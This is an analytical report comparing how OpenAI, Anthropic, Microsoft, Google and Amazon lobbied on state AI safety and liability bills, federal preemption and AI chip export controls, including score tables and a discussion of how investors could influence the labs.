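Anthropic gave cautious support to a bill that Google opposed, even though Google and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic. The cost of complying may be part of the explanation, because Anthropic already had a written safety policy, which it called a "reasonable burden" for a company of its size. But Google DeepMind had one too, so cost cannot be the whole explanation. Google also had more to lose in a lawsuit, and Anthropic's leaders had told the Senate a year earlier that catastrophic misuse was close.

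### Disclosure in California and New York

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener tried again with SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not specify when a developer must pay for a catastrophe, so victims have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

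Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said it would still prefer a federal law but that the development of powerful AI would continue in the meantime. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have spared OpenAI a separate Californian process.

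New York passed its own version, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Miller (2026) notes in *It's just a bill*, an extract from the newsletter Transformer, that the original bill required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement after the industry objected. OpenAI later said it had worked with legislators in both states. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have no recorded positions of their own on either law.

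### The Illinois liability shield

The labs disagreed most sharply in Illinois, where Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill would shield a developer that had published a safety plan and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) adds that a developer would count as complying if it accepted the European Union's safety requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The law would lapse once overlapping federal rules took effect.

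The Illinois bill defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, including harm from biological and nuclear weapons. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

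Suppose a developer tests a new model carelessly and misses that it gives good instructions for making a virus, which someone then uses to kill 500 people. Under SB 1047, the developer would have faced a serious risk of liability, because careless testing is a failure of reasonable care. Under SB 3444, it would owe nothing if it had published its documents, since carelessness is not usually recklessness. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that this was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on a company's state of mind.

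OpenAI first defended the bill's approach as reducing the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. It changed its position in mid-May, when OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the "liability safe harbor" and had been silent about that part of the bill. She said the company had backed the bill as a step towards matching state rules to national standards.

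Her explanation is only partly convincing. The provision on federal and European rules closely resembles what OpenAI had asked of California nine months earlier, so OpenAI may really have cared about it. But the bill's official summary listed the shield first, and a company that testifies for a bill should expect people to assume it supports the main provision.

SB 3444 was still in committee at the end of March, with a deadline of 24 April. Illinois later passed a different bill, SB 315, which grew out of one that Anthropic had supported from the start. Both labs endorsed SB 315, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, as reported in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

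SB 315 does not shield developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the laws in California and New York and adding the outside audits that New York had dropped. An earlier version would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, according to Munis. The audits do not create liability for a catastrophe, but an audit report that a company had ignored its own safety plan would help anyone suing it.

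The trade groups also objected to the audits. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for the association NetChoice that they created an "impossible compliance obligation". CCIA (2026) asked Pritzker to veto the bill, and WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Chamber of Progress, which lists Google and Amazon as partners, also wrote against it. The groups had a point about the auditors, since no national standards existed for them to apply. But in May, before CCIA asked for the veto, legislators amended the bill to clarify who could do an audit and how auditors would protect trade secrets, and to delay the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* lists Anthropic among those who had asked for changes.

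Google did not answer a request for comment on SB 315, according to a news story on longform.social. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has a recorded position of its own. The labs were publicly supporting a law that groups linked to Google and Amazon were trying to stop.

### Federal preemption

A company that cannot persuade all fifty states to limit its liability can ask Congress for a national law that preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. Federal preemption can remove liability as well as regulations, because Americans who sue over an injury mostly rely on state law.

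How much state liability a federal law overrides depends on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient had sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. Federal law barred states from imposing "requirements" on approved medical devices that differed from the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that the ordinary duty to take care counted as a requirement, and the manufacturer won. An AI law with similar wording could block the customer's suit against Anthropic over the poisonous gas, while a law that overrode only state rules on safety plans and audits would not.

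OpenAI and Google both asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in their 2025 Action Plan proposals. Meyer wrote that more than 700 state AI bills were pending at the time. OpenAI paired preemption with voluntary testing, so no mandatory federal duties would have replaced the state ones. Google wanted a national framework for frontier AI and a federal privacy law that would also override state laws. Anthropic's proposal did not ask for preemption, according to Meyer's comparison.

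That spring, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Microsoft's Smith gave the idea qualified support at the Senate hearing in May. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times the same month, arguing that ten years of inaction was too blunt when AI was changing so fast. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic had publicly opposed a ban that Amazon and Google, its main investors, were reportedly lobbying for, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they controlled its policy.

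In 2026, members of Congress again proposed overriding state AI laws, usually while adding some federal duties. The House draft from Obernolte and Trahan would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws. It would create a federal duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty of care is a basis for liability, so the Senate draft might replace state liability with federal liability rather than abolish it.

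OpenAI's approach also changed. Lehane called its work in the states "reverse federalism", in which similar laws in several states would become the model for a national one. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointed out that OpenAI's president was also helping to fund a political group that wanted to preempt the states. The two efforts are compatible if OpenAI wants a single national rule that it can accept, but harder to reconcile if it values the state laws for their own sake. Anthropic said in June that it would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strict as its own plan.

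The case for preemption is weaker than it was in 2024. California, New York and Illinois now use much the same definitions and thresholds, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the three laws as effectively a national standard. Companies now have little reason to complain about a patchwork of frontier safety rules, though they still face different state laws on matters such as chatbots for children. Privacy advocates still opposed every form of preemption at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

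### The attorneys general sue OpenAI

A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, while the White House and Congress were discussing a deal. The deal would have limited some state AI laws in return for support for a child safety bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press, which reported the suits in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), also counted more than a dozen private cases. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

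SB 3444 would not have helped OpenAI in these suits, because its liability protection applied only to disasters with at least 100 victims or $1 billion of damage. A federal law that overrode state rules on frontier safety plans might not help either, since a claim that a company misled people about its product does not depend on any special AI law. These suits would be covered only by broad preemption that included general consumer law as it applies to chatbots. OpenAI has more to gain from such preemption now than it did in 2024, but Congress would find it hard to take these cases from the states during a dispute about children's deaths.

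The cloud partners stand to lose less than OpenAI from the lawsuits. If the suits cost OpenAI $1 billion, Microsoft would lose about $270 million through its 27% stake and Amazon about $50 million through its 5% stake. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so it would have difficulty shifting the blame to another company.

### Did OpenAI move towards Microsoft?

OpenAI and Microsoft both opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and both wanted to restrain state regulation in 2025. Few of Microsoft's positions after that are on record. OpenAI backed a liability shield, then rejected it within about a month. It also endorsed a mandatory-audit law that the large technology companies' trade groups were fighting. Its position ended up closer to Anthropic's than to any that Microsoft is known to have taken.

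OpenAI rejected the shield after a month of harsh criticism over it, which is enough to explain the decision. The rejection also came less than three weeks after the April amendment freed OpenAI to sell on any cloud. That timing fits resource dependence theory, which predicts that a lab will speak more freely once it depends less on one supplier, but there is no evidence that Microsoft had wanted the shield.

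Anthropic's disagreements with its investors follow a clearer pattern. State laws can affect Google's and Amazon's large businesses in many ways, so the two companies and their trade groups tend to resist state technology laws in general. Anthropic sells little besides Claude, and it benefits if customers and governments see it as the careful developer. It told investors in its listing documents, which Lansing quotes, that the rules it advocates could slow its growth "relative to competitors", and Amazon and Google bought or kept their shares knowing this.

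In the table, a positive score for the Illinois shield means support for protecting developers from liability. The SB 1047 column shows positions as of August 2024, so Anthropic gets +1 for its second letter; its July letter alone would have earned −1. Microsoft gets only +1 on preemption because Smith's public support was lukewarm. Amazon gets no score there because the report of its lobbying relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic's change from −2 to +1 overstates the shift in its position, because the 2025 ban came with no federal safety law in exchange.

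| Company | SB 1047, August 2024 | Preemption, spring 2025 | Illinois shield, April 2026 | Illinois shield, late 2026 | Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Preemption, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −2 | +2 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Microsoft | −2 | +1 | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | +1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Google | −2 | +2 | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | – | – |

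## Export controls on AI chips

Amazon mostly let trade groups speak for it on the state safety bills, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke publicly about chip exports in February 2025. Two months later, Anthropic asked the government for nearly the opposite of what he wanted.

The United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The five companies have argued less about that rule than about how many chips other countries may buy and, more recently, how far Congress should limit the president's power to approve sales to China.

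### Buying chips and selling computing

A cloud company buys chips and sells access to them, so it can welcome one export control and oppose another. Suppose Nvidia can make 1 million chips in a quarter and its customers want 1.2 million, including 150,000 ordered by a Chinese internet company. If the government blocks that order, the shortage falls from 200,000 chips to 50,000, and Microsoft gets its chips sooner or more cheaply. The Chinese company also has fewer chips to compete with for cloud customers in countries such as Indonesia.

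If the government limited the number of American chips that can go to Indonesia, Microsoft couldn't install enough for its customers there, who want computers nearby so that their software responds quickly. Customers worried about running short might sign with another provider. Microsoft should therefore oppose this limit as firmly as it supports the ban on the Chinese order.

A lab that rents all its computers in the United States may gain from both measures, because chips that cannot go to Indonesia could go to American data centers instead.

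### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule covered chips and model weights, and it sorted countries into three tiers. Tier 1 countries, fewer than 20 close allies such as Canada and the United Kingdom, faced few restrictions. Tier 3 countries, including China and Russia, could not buy advanced chips. Most of the world was in Tier 2, which GZERO Media says included India, Switzerland and Israel.

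A typical Tier 2 country could import up to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s over three years, or more if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. A large American cloud company could apply for a general authorisation with separate limits, which required it to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. If Microsoft had owned a million H100s, it could have installed at most 70,000 of them in Singapore.

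Small orders were exempt from the caps. A Tier 2 buyer could get up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, a quantity that Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) valued at roughly $40 million. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 1,700 H100s could have done the same training in about ten weeks.

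Companies had until 15 May 2025 to prepare, which gave them four months to persuade the new Trump administration to change the rule.

### The cloud companies' objections

Brad Smith made Microsoft's case on 27 February in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, asking the administration to abolish the caps and stop putting friendly countries in Tier 2. He named nine of them, including Poland, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and said that Microsoft and many other American companies had significant data centres there. He argued that customers in these countries could no longer be confident of getting enough computing power from American companies and would turn to Chinese suppliers.

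Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. The requirement to keep half of its computing there would therefore have constrained it little. It objected to the limits on individual countries.

Smith wanted to keep the part of the rule that set security standards for data centres receiving advanced chips, and he asked for more money for the Commerce Department to enforce them. According to Meyer, Microsoft said this would stop Chinese companies from renting chips through small data-centre providers in Asia and the Middle East that asked customers few questions. It would also have helped Microsoft commercially, because those providers compete with it and would have found the standards harder to meet.

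Jassy made a similar argument about allies a few hours after Smith's post. He said that if America did not supply them with chips, it would "give up that business and those relationships" to other countries, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also called for changes. In its Action Plan proposal in March, Google complained that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" and asked the government to consider the effect on American market share, according to Just Security.

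The three hyperscalers thus agreed with each other, as expected of companies with data centres around the world. Their warning about Chinese suppliers depended on how many chips Huawei and others could spare for export, and the hyperscalers had an obvious reason to assume the number was large.

### Anthropic against its own investors

Anthropic told the Commerce Department in April 2025 to keep the rule and strengthen it. It wanted more money for enforcement and a lower limit on orders exempt from government review. A smuggler could use ten shell companies to buy 1,700 H100s each, just under the limit, and obtain 17,000 chips worth about $400 million without any review. The Trump administration's November 2026 remote-access rule set its limit at about 760 H100s, less than half as many.

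Anthropic proposed letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres get more chips if their governments signed agreements to prevent smuggling. This would have helped Microsoft and Amazon in some places, but only after governments had negotiated. In its Action Plan proposal the month before, Anthropic had also asked for a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing controls.

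Anthropic estimated that by 2027 training AI could cost ten times as much in countries with older chips as in countries with the latest American technology. It also wrote that computing power doubles every two years, and at that rate a tenfold gap takes more than six and a half years to develop. The estimate therefore assumes that the other countries would be limited to chips from about 2020. That assumption became less realistic for China once the United States began to approve sales of newer chips. Anthropic's argument about split orders is much stronger because it does not depend on a forecast.

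The clearest conflict on record between Anthropic and its investors was over the diffusion rule. Amazon and Google had both publicly criticised the rule, while Anthropic asked for a stricter one. Microsoft, which held no stake in Anthropic at the time, largely agreed with Amazon and Google, so Anthropic's position was no closer to its investors' than to Microsoft's.

Anthropic had its own commercial reasons for supporting the controls. They would slow its Chinese competitors, and it argued that the caps would steer the building of large data centres to the United States, where it wanted more computing power. By supporting the controls publicly, Anthropic followed its own interests where they differed from those of its two largest suppliers.

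### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's position was much closer to Microsoft's. In the company's Action Plan proposal of 13 March, Lehane (2025) suggested keeping the three tiers but moving most countries into the top one. A country could qualify by committing to "democratic AI principles" and presenting a relatively low risk that chips would leak to China. Tier 2 would contain only countries with a record of failing to prevent such leaks, and even there, sufficiently secure data centres could buy advanced chips. OpenAI also wanted to abolish the caps on each country's computing power.

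OpenAI was tougher on China, for which it wanted to keep the existing chip controls and suggested extending them to the components of AI chips and data centres. It also proposed coordinated bans on Huawei's chips in friendly countries. Those bans would have protected the market for American chips and for the American models that run on them.

OpenAI may have been following Microsoft, its investor, which had published its argument two weeks earlier. But Amazon and Google, which held no shares in OpenAI at the time, also disliked the caps. OpenAI also had its own plans. It described its market as every country that would rather build on American technology than on Chinese technology, and it proposed a compact among allies to make data centres easier to finance.

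The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before the compliance date, without making clear what would replace it (WorldECR, 2025). Later that month OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. The UAE had been in Tier 2, and Microsoft was already developing data centres there with G42. A lab planning a project of that size would have wanted the caps removed regardless of who owned its shares.

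### The GAIN AI Act

The next proposal, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, divided the industry differently. It would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. The Senate passed it on 9 October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defence bill.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) describes the Senate text of the act. Before selling chips to a Chinese company under an export licence, Nvidia would have had to offer them to American buyers through a public notice, and a buyer such as Amazon could have taken them. Nvidia would also have had to certify that no American orders were waiting and that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog in the next 12 months. The requirement covered sales to about two dozen "countries of concern", which did not include Poland or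 India.

The bill would also have exempted trusted American operators, including cloud companies, from needing a licence each time they sent chips to their own data centres abroad, provided they met security and ownership standards. Microsoft had asked in February for fewer limits on its foreign sites and tighter ones on who else could get the chips, and the bill offered both.

Microsoft publicly supported the bill to restrict Nvidia's exports to China. Officials in Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed on 14 November by Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). The Journal also listed Anthropic as a supporter and said that Google and Meta had taken no position. OpenAI has no recorded position either. It had recently announced large chip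 deals with Nvidia and AMD, the two companies with the most to lose from the bill, so it had good reason not to take a position.

Google had less to gain than Microsoft or Amazon from getting Nvidia chips sooner, because it runs Gemini on its own TPUs. It does, however, rent Nvidia chips to its cloud customers.

Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all supported the bill, but probably for different reasons. Dario Amodei had given Anthropic's reason a few weeks earlier in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), where he wrote that the real danger to America's lead was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips" that China could not make itself. Anthropic would presumably have supported the bill even without its provisions on American buyers. Microsoft and Amazon wanted chips and easier rules for their foreign sites. The Decoder's *Tech giants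 push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* stressed the priority they would get.

The GAIN AI Act is poor evidence of convergence because nobody had to change position to support it. Anthropic wanted fewer AI chips to go to China in April 2025 and still did in November. Microsoft had opposed caps on its own sites in friendly countries, and the bill did not include any.

### The case against the bill

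Nvidia said the bill would restrict competition around the world, and denied that it ever left American customers short to supply foreign ones. If that was true, Nvidia could usually have made the certification honestly, and the bill would have harmed it less than it feared. The main difficulty was the bill's wording. Brookings, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the bill measured a backlog against "commercially standard" delivery times, which a regulator could interpret more strictly than Nvidia did. A chipmaker that relies on other companies' factories can also fall behind because of delays it doesn't control.

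Brookings thought the first claim would lower the price of American chips, because a Chinese buyer has less reason to negotiate seriously if another buyer can take the chips at the last minute. Foreign chipmakers would also learn from the public notices what Nvidia was about to sell. Microsoft and Amazon would benefit from cheaper chips and from the power to stop a particular sale. A hyperscaler could have bought 10,000 chips partly to keep them away from a Chinese competitor.

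The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, called the bill protectionism in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. The bill would have applied even to older chips that Nvidia could otherwise sell to China, and CSIS did not think rationing those had much to do with national security. CSIS also doubted there was a shortage, quoting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years.

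The cloud companies' own executives partly agreed. At the end of October, Jassy said that Amazon's bottleneck was perhaps electrical power, though it might later be chips. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said her company had been short of space or power, not really chips. Two weeks later, the Journal reported that both companies supported a bill that would give them priority in buying chips. They may have been planning for later shortages, or they may have cared more about the exemption for their foreign sites, which would help them even without a shortage. Brookings collected these remarks and published its criticism even though, as it disclosed, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors.

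Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill that December, after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. The same month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if it paid the government 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case, subject to security and supply requirements. The supply requirements retained part of the GAIN proposal, but under rules that the administration could change by itself.

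### Three bills in 2026

In 2026 Congress tried to make the controls harder for a president to relax. In July senators added three bills to their version of the next defence bill, and China condemned the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more control over chip exports. The latest version would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This overlaps with the Commerce Department's November rule, but a later administration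 can repeal a departmental rule far more easily than a law.

**The Chip Security Act** targets smuggling. It would require exporters to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), the Senate version would also require a tracking mechanism on each advanced chip. Negotiators have since allowed monitoring of a buyer's inventory as an alternative. Today, if a company in Malaysia bought 5,000 chips and secretly shipped 2,000 of them to Shenzhen, the seller might never find out. With tracking, those 2,000 chips would report an unexpected location or fail to report.

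**The MATCH Act** covers chipmaking machines, the most important of which come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States would ask its allies to restrict sales to Chinese chip factories and give them 150 days to align their rules with its own. If they refused, it would apply its own controls to their companies. An earlier draft banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission.

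None of the three bills revives the diffusion rule's caps on friendly countries. A hyperscaler could still build a data centre of any size in Poland, but it might have to track the chips and check more carefully who rents them.

The bills had broad political support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March. But the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, wrote to congressional leaders on 3 September asking them to keep all three out of the defence bill. ITI argued that the tracking bill would reinforce a belief abroad that American products "cannot be trusted", and it called the 18-month period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". The concern about trust has some merit for cloud companies. Smith had also worried about foreign customers' confidence, though over chip shortages rather than surveillance.

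Anthropic supports all three bills, and Axios reported in September that the company was leaving ITI over them. None of the other four companies has a recorded position of its own. ITI, whose members include OpenAI and Google, said there was broad consensus among its members against the bills. This suggests that neither company objected strongly to the letter, but it doesn't show that either would have written one itself.

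Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, so their silence on the 2026 bills is a little surprising. These bills would also keep chips away from Chinese buyers, when shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity were limiting supply. But they give American cloud companies no priority in buying chips and no exemption for foreign sites, and they add tracking and limits on remote customers. This fits the explanation that the two companies supported the earlier bill for its commercial benefits and not mainly to hold China back.

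### The defence bill in December 2026

Nvidia and AMD spent September lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). By December Nvidia was in a much weaker position. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) that on 3 December Huang, Nvidia's CEO, told the Senate Banking Committee he now believed smugglers were diverting computers with Nvidia chips.

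Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, complained in his opening statement that Chinese developers were also remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If chips were going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Scott had publicly supported the three bills for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it in the defence bill. The three bills were close to becoming law, but the defence bill's final text was still to come on 4 December, so they could still fail or change. Congress had dropped the GAIN AI Act at about the same stage a year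 earlier. This time Nvidia was making concessions, and that week it announced that foreign cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

### Chip designers with an interest in chip rules

Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, which complicates their interests. A law that forced Nvidia to serve American customers before Chinese ones would help Amazon's cloud business by making Nvidia's chips easier to get in the United States. But it may hurt Amazon's chip business, because fewer companies would then take the trouble to adapt their software to Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, which suggests that it cared more about its cloud business or did not expect the law to reduce demand for Trainium by much.

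Controls based on a chip's performance also apply to Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium if they are powerful enough, and sending a chip to one's own data centre abroad counts as an export. The diffusion rule's caps would therefore have restricted Google's TPUs in India as well as its Nvidia chips. Google's complaint about burdens on cloud companies also covers its interest in using its own chips abroad. Google and Amazon have more reason to support the MATCH Act, because it would slow the Chinese factories that make rival AI chips, but neither has said whether it supports the Act.

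Anthropic's relationship with Nvidia became closer while Anthropic was campaigning against Nvidia's sales. The Journal reported Anthropic's support for the GAIN AI Act on 13 November 2025, and five days later Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft joined the investment, although it had publicly supported the act and Nvidia was lobbying against it. Anthropic still supported export controls ten months later, when it backed all three bills that Nvidia was trying to remove or weaken.

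Anthropic could risk annoying Nvidia because it also trains and runs Claude on Trainium and TPUs. Resource dependence theory would predict this, and also that OpenAI, which relied more heavily on Nvidia, would be quieter. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI has said nothing on record about the GAIN AI Act or the 2026 bills, though it asked for strict chip controls on China in March 2025. Its silence is only weak evidence of Nvidia's influence, since companies ignore most bills. But if a supplier influenced either lab on export controls, Nvidia, rather than Microsoft or Amazon, most likely influenced OpenAI.

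### Scores for export controls

The diffusion rule, with its caps on exports to friendly countries, has a separate score from controls on sales to China. OpenAI and the three cloud companies all get −1 on the diffusion rule because they asked for major changes but did not campaign to scrap every part of it. Anthropic gets +2, three points from both of its main investors. Amazon has no score for the GAIN AI Act because its support was private and the news report of it relied on unnamed sources. Google has none because a news report that it had "no position" does not count as a declaration of neutrality.

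| Company | Diffusion rule, spring 2025 | Controls on China, spring 2025 | GAIN AI Act, November 2025 | Three chip bills, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1 | +2 | – | – |
| Microsoft | −1 | +1 | +2 | – |
| Anthropic | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Google | −1 | – | – | – |
| Amazon | −1 | – | – | – |

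## Ownership, computing and sales contracts as channels of influence

In April 2025 Anthropic asked for stricter limits on chip exports while its two largest suppliers, Amazon and Google, were asking for looser ones. There is no record that either company tried to stop Anthropic. Whether they could have depends on the rights their shares and contracts give them.

### Votes and board seats

A shareholder with enough votes can influence what a company tells Congress by replacing the directors, who can replace the chief executive. Amazon and Google cannot do this at Anthropic because their Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares, have no vote except where the law requires one. Delaware law, for instance, lets holders of non-voting shares vote on some changes that would harm their class.

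Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds one special share with 50.1% of the general vote. Zinner explains that this vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four. According to Anthropic's registration statement, nonvoting Class N shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore could not gain votes by converting its own shares, but a buyer could gain them by purchasing those shares. Even if one buyer acquired all of Amazon's and Google's shares, the founders could still outvote it.

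The lack of votes also makes the relationship harder to follow. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's lists of principal holders and related persons cover holders of voting securities, so its largest commercial partners are left out of the sections meant to reveal such ties.

Microsoft's history with OpenAI shows that a partner can have a lot of power without votes, though the example concerns who ran OpenAI rather than a law. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023. It offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

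Microsoft then got a non-voting observer on the board, who could attend meetings and see confidential papers. An observer can learn early that a lab plans to endorse a bill, and can object, but cannot block the decision. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Altman had called for licences six months before the observer arrived, and OpenAI sent its letter against SB 1047 about six weeks after the observer left. The seat therefore explains neither position well, although Microsoft could have discussed the bill with OpenAI before giving it up.

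For most of 2025, OpenAI could not reorganise its ownership without Microsoft's agreement, which gave Microsoft more leverage than an observer would have. OpenAI listed Microsoft's support for the new structure first among the October 2025 terms. During those months, OpenAI argued against state AI laws and government approval of models, while Microsoft's Brad Smith was milder on both. If Microsoft was using its consent to shape OpenAI's lobbying, OpenAI still opposed regulation more strongly than Microsoft did in public.

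OpenAI also put pressure on Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that, during the negotiations, OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. Under the resulting structure, OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the commercial arm, so Microsoft's large stake does not give it a board seat.

### Money with conditions

An investor that promises money in stages can refuse a later payment if the lab misses a target. The publicly known conditions are commercial. Google's later payments to Anthropic depend partly on revenue and Amazon's on computing capacity, though Rijo notes that Anthropic redacted the figures. If Anthropic meets its targets, Google cannot withhold the money over policy advocacy, such as a letter to a governor.

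A cloud partner has more discretion when a lab misses a target on which payment depends. Suppose Anthropic falls 3% short of a revenue target in the month it plans to endorse a bill that Google opposes. Google could choose whether to pay anyway, and Anthropic would have a reason to be agreeable to Google while it waits for the decision. Amazon has already used this kind of discretion in OpenAI's favor by paying it early, and there is no sign that Amazon asked for anything on policy in return.

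Funding conditions can also limit how the money is used. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, but only to cover rent on Broadcom's equipment. The interest rate is normally 9%, rising to 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. These terms are strict, but they concern payment for chips.

Anthropic now has much less to lose than it once did if Google or Amazon refuses a payment. It can still ask Google for $10 billion and Amazon for up to $15 billion, a total of up to $25 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Its contractual payments for the twelve months from the end of September total about $70.7 billion. Losing the $25 billion would be unpleasant, but Anthropic could still pay its bills.

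Most of the new money came from investors who do not sell computing to Anthropic. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, compared with $26 billion in the private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies (Anthropic, 2026).

Cloud partners had more leverage over Anthropic in 2024, when the company had far less money. That August, Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious support while trade groups with ties to Amazon and Google were fighting the bill. Three months later, Amazon committed another $4 billion to Anthropic, which it would have been unlikely to do if it meant to punish the company for its position.

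### Priority for scarce computers

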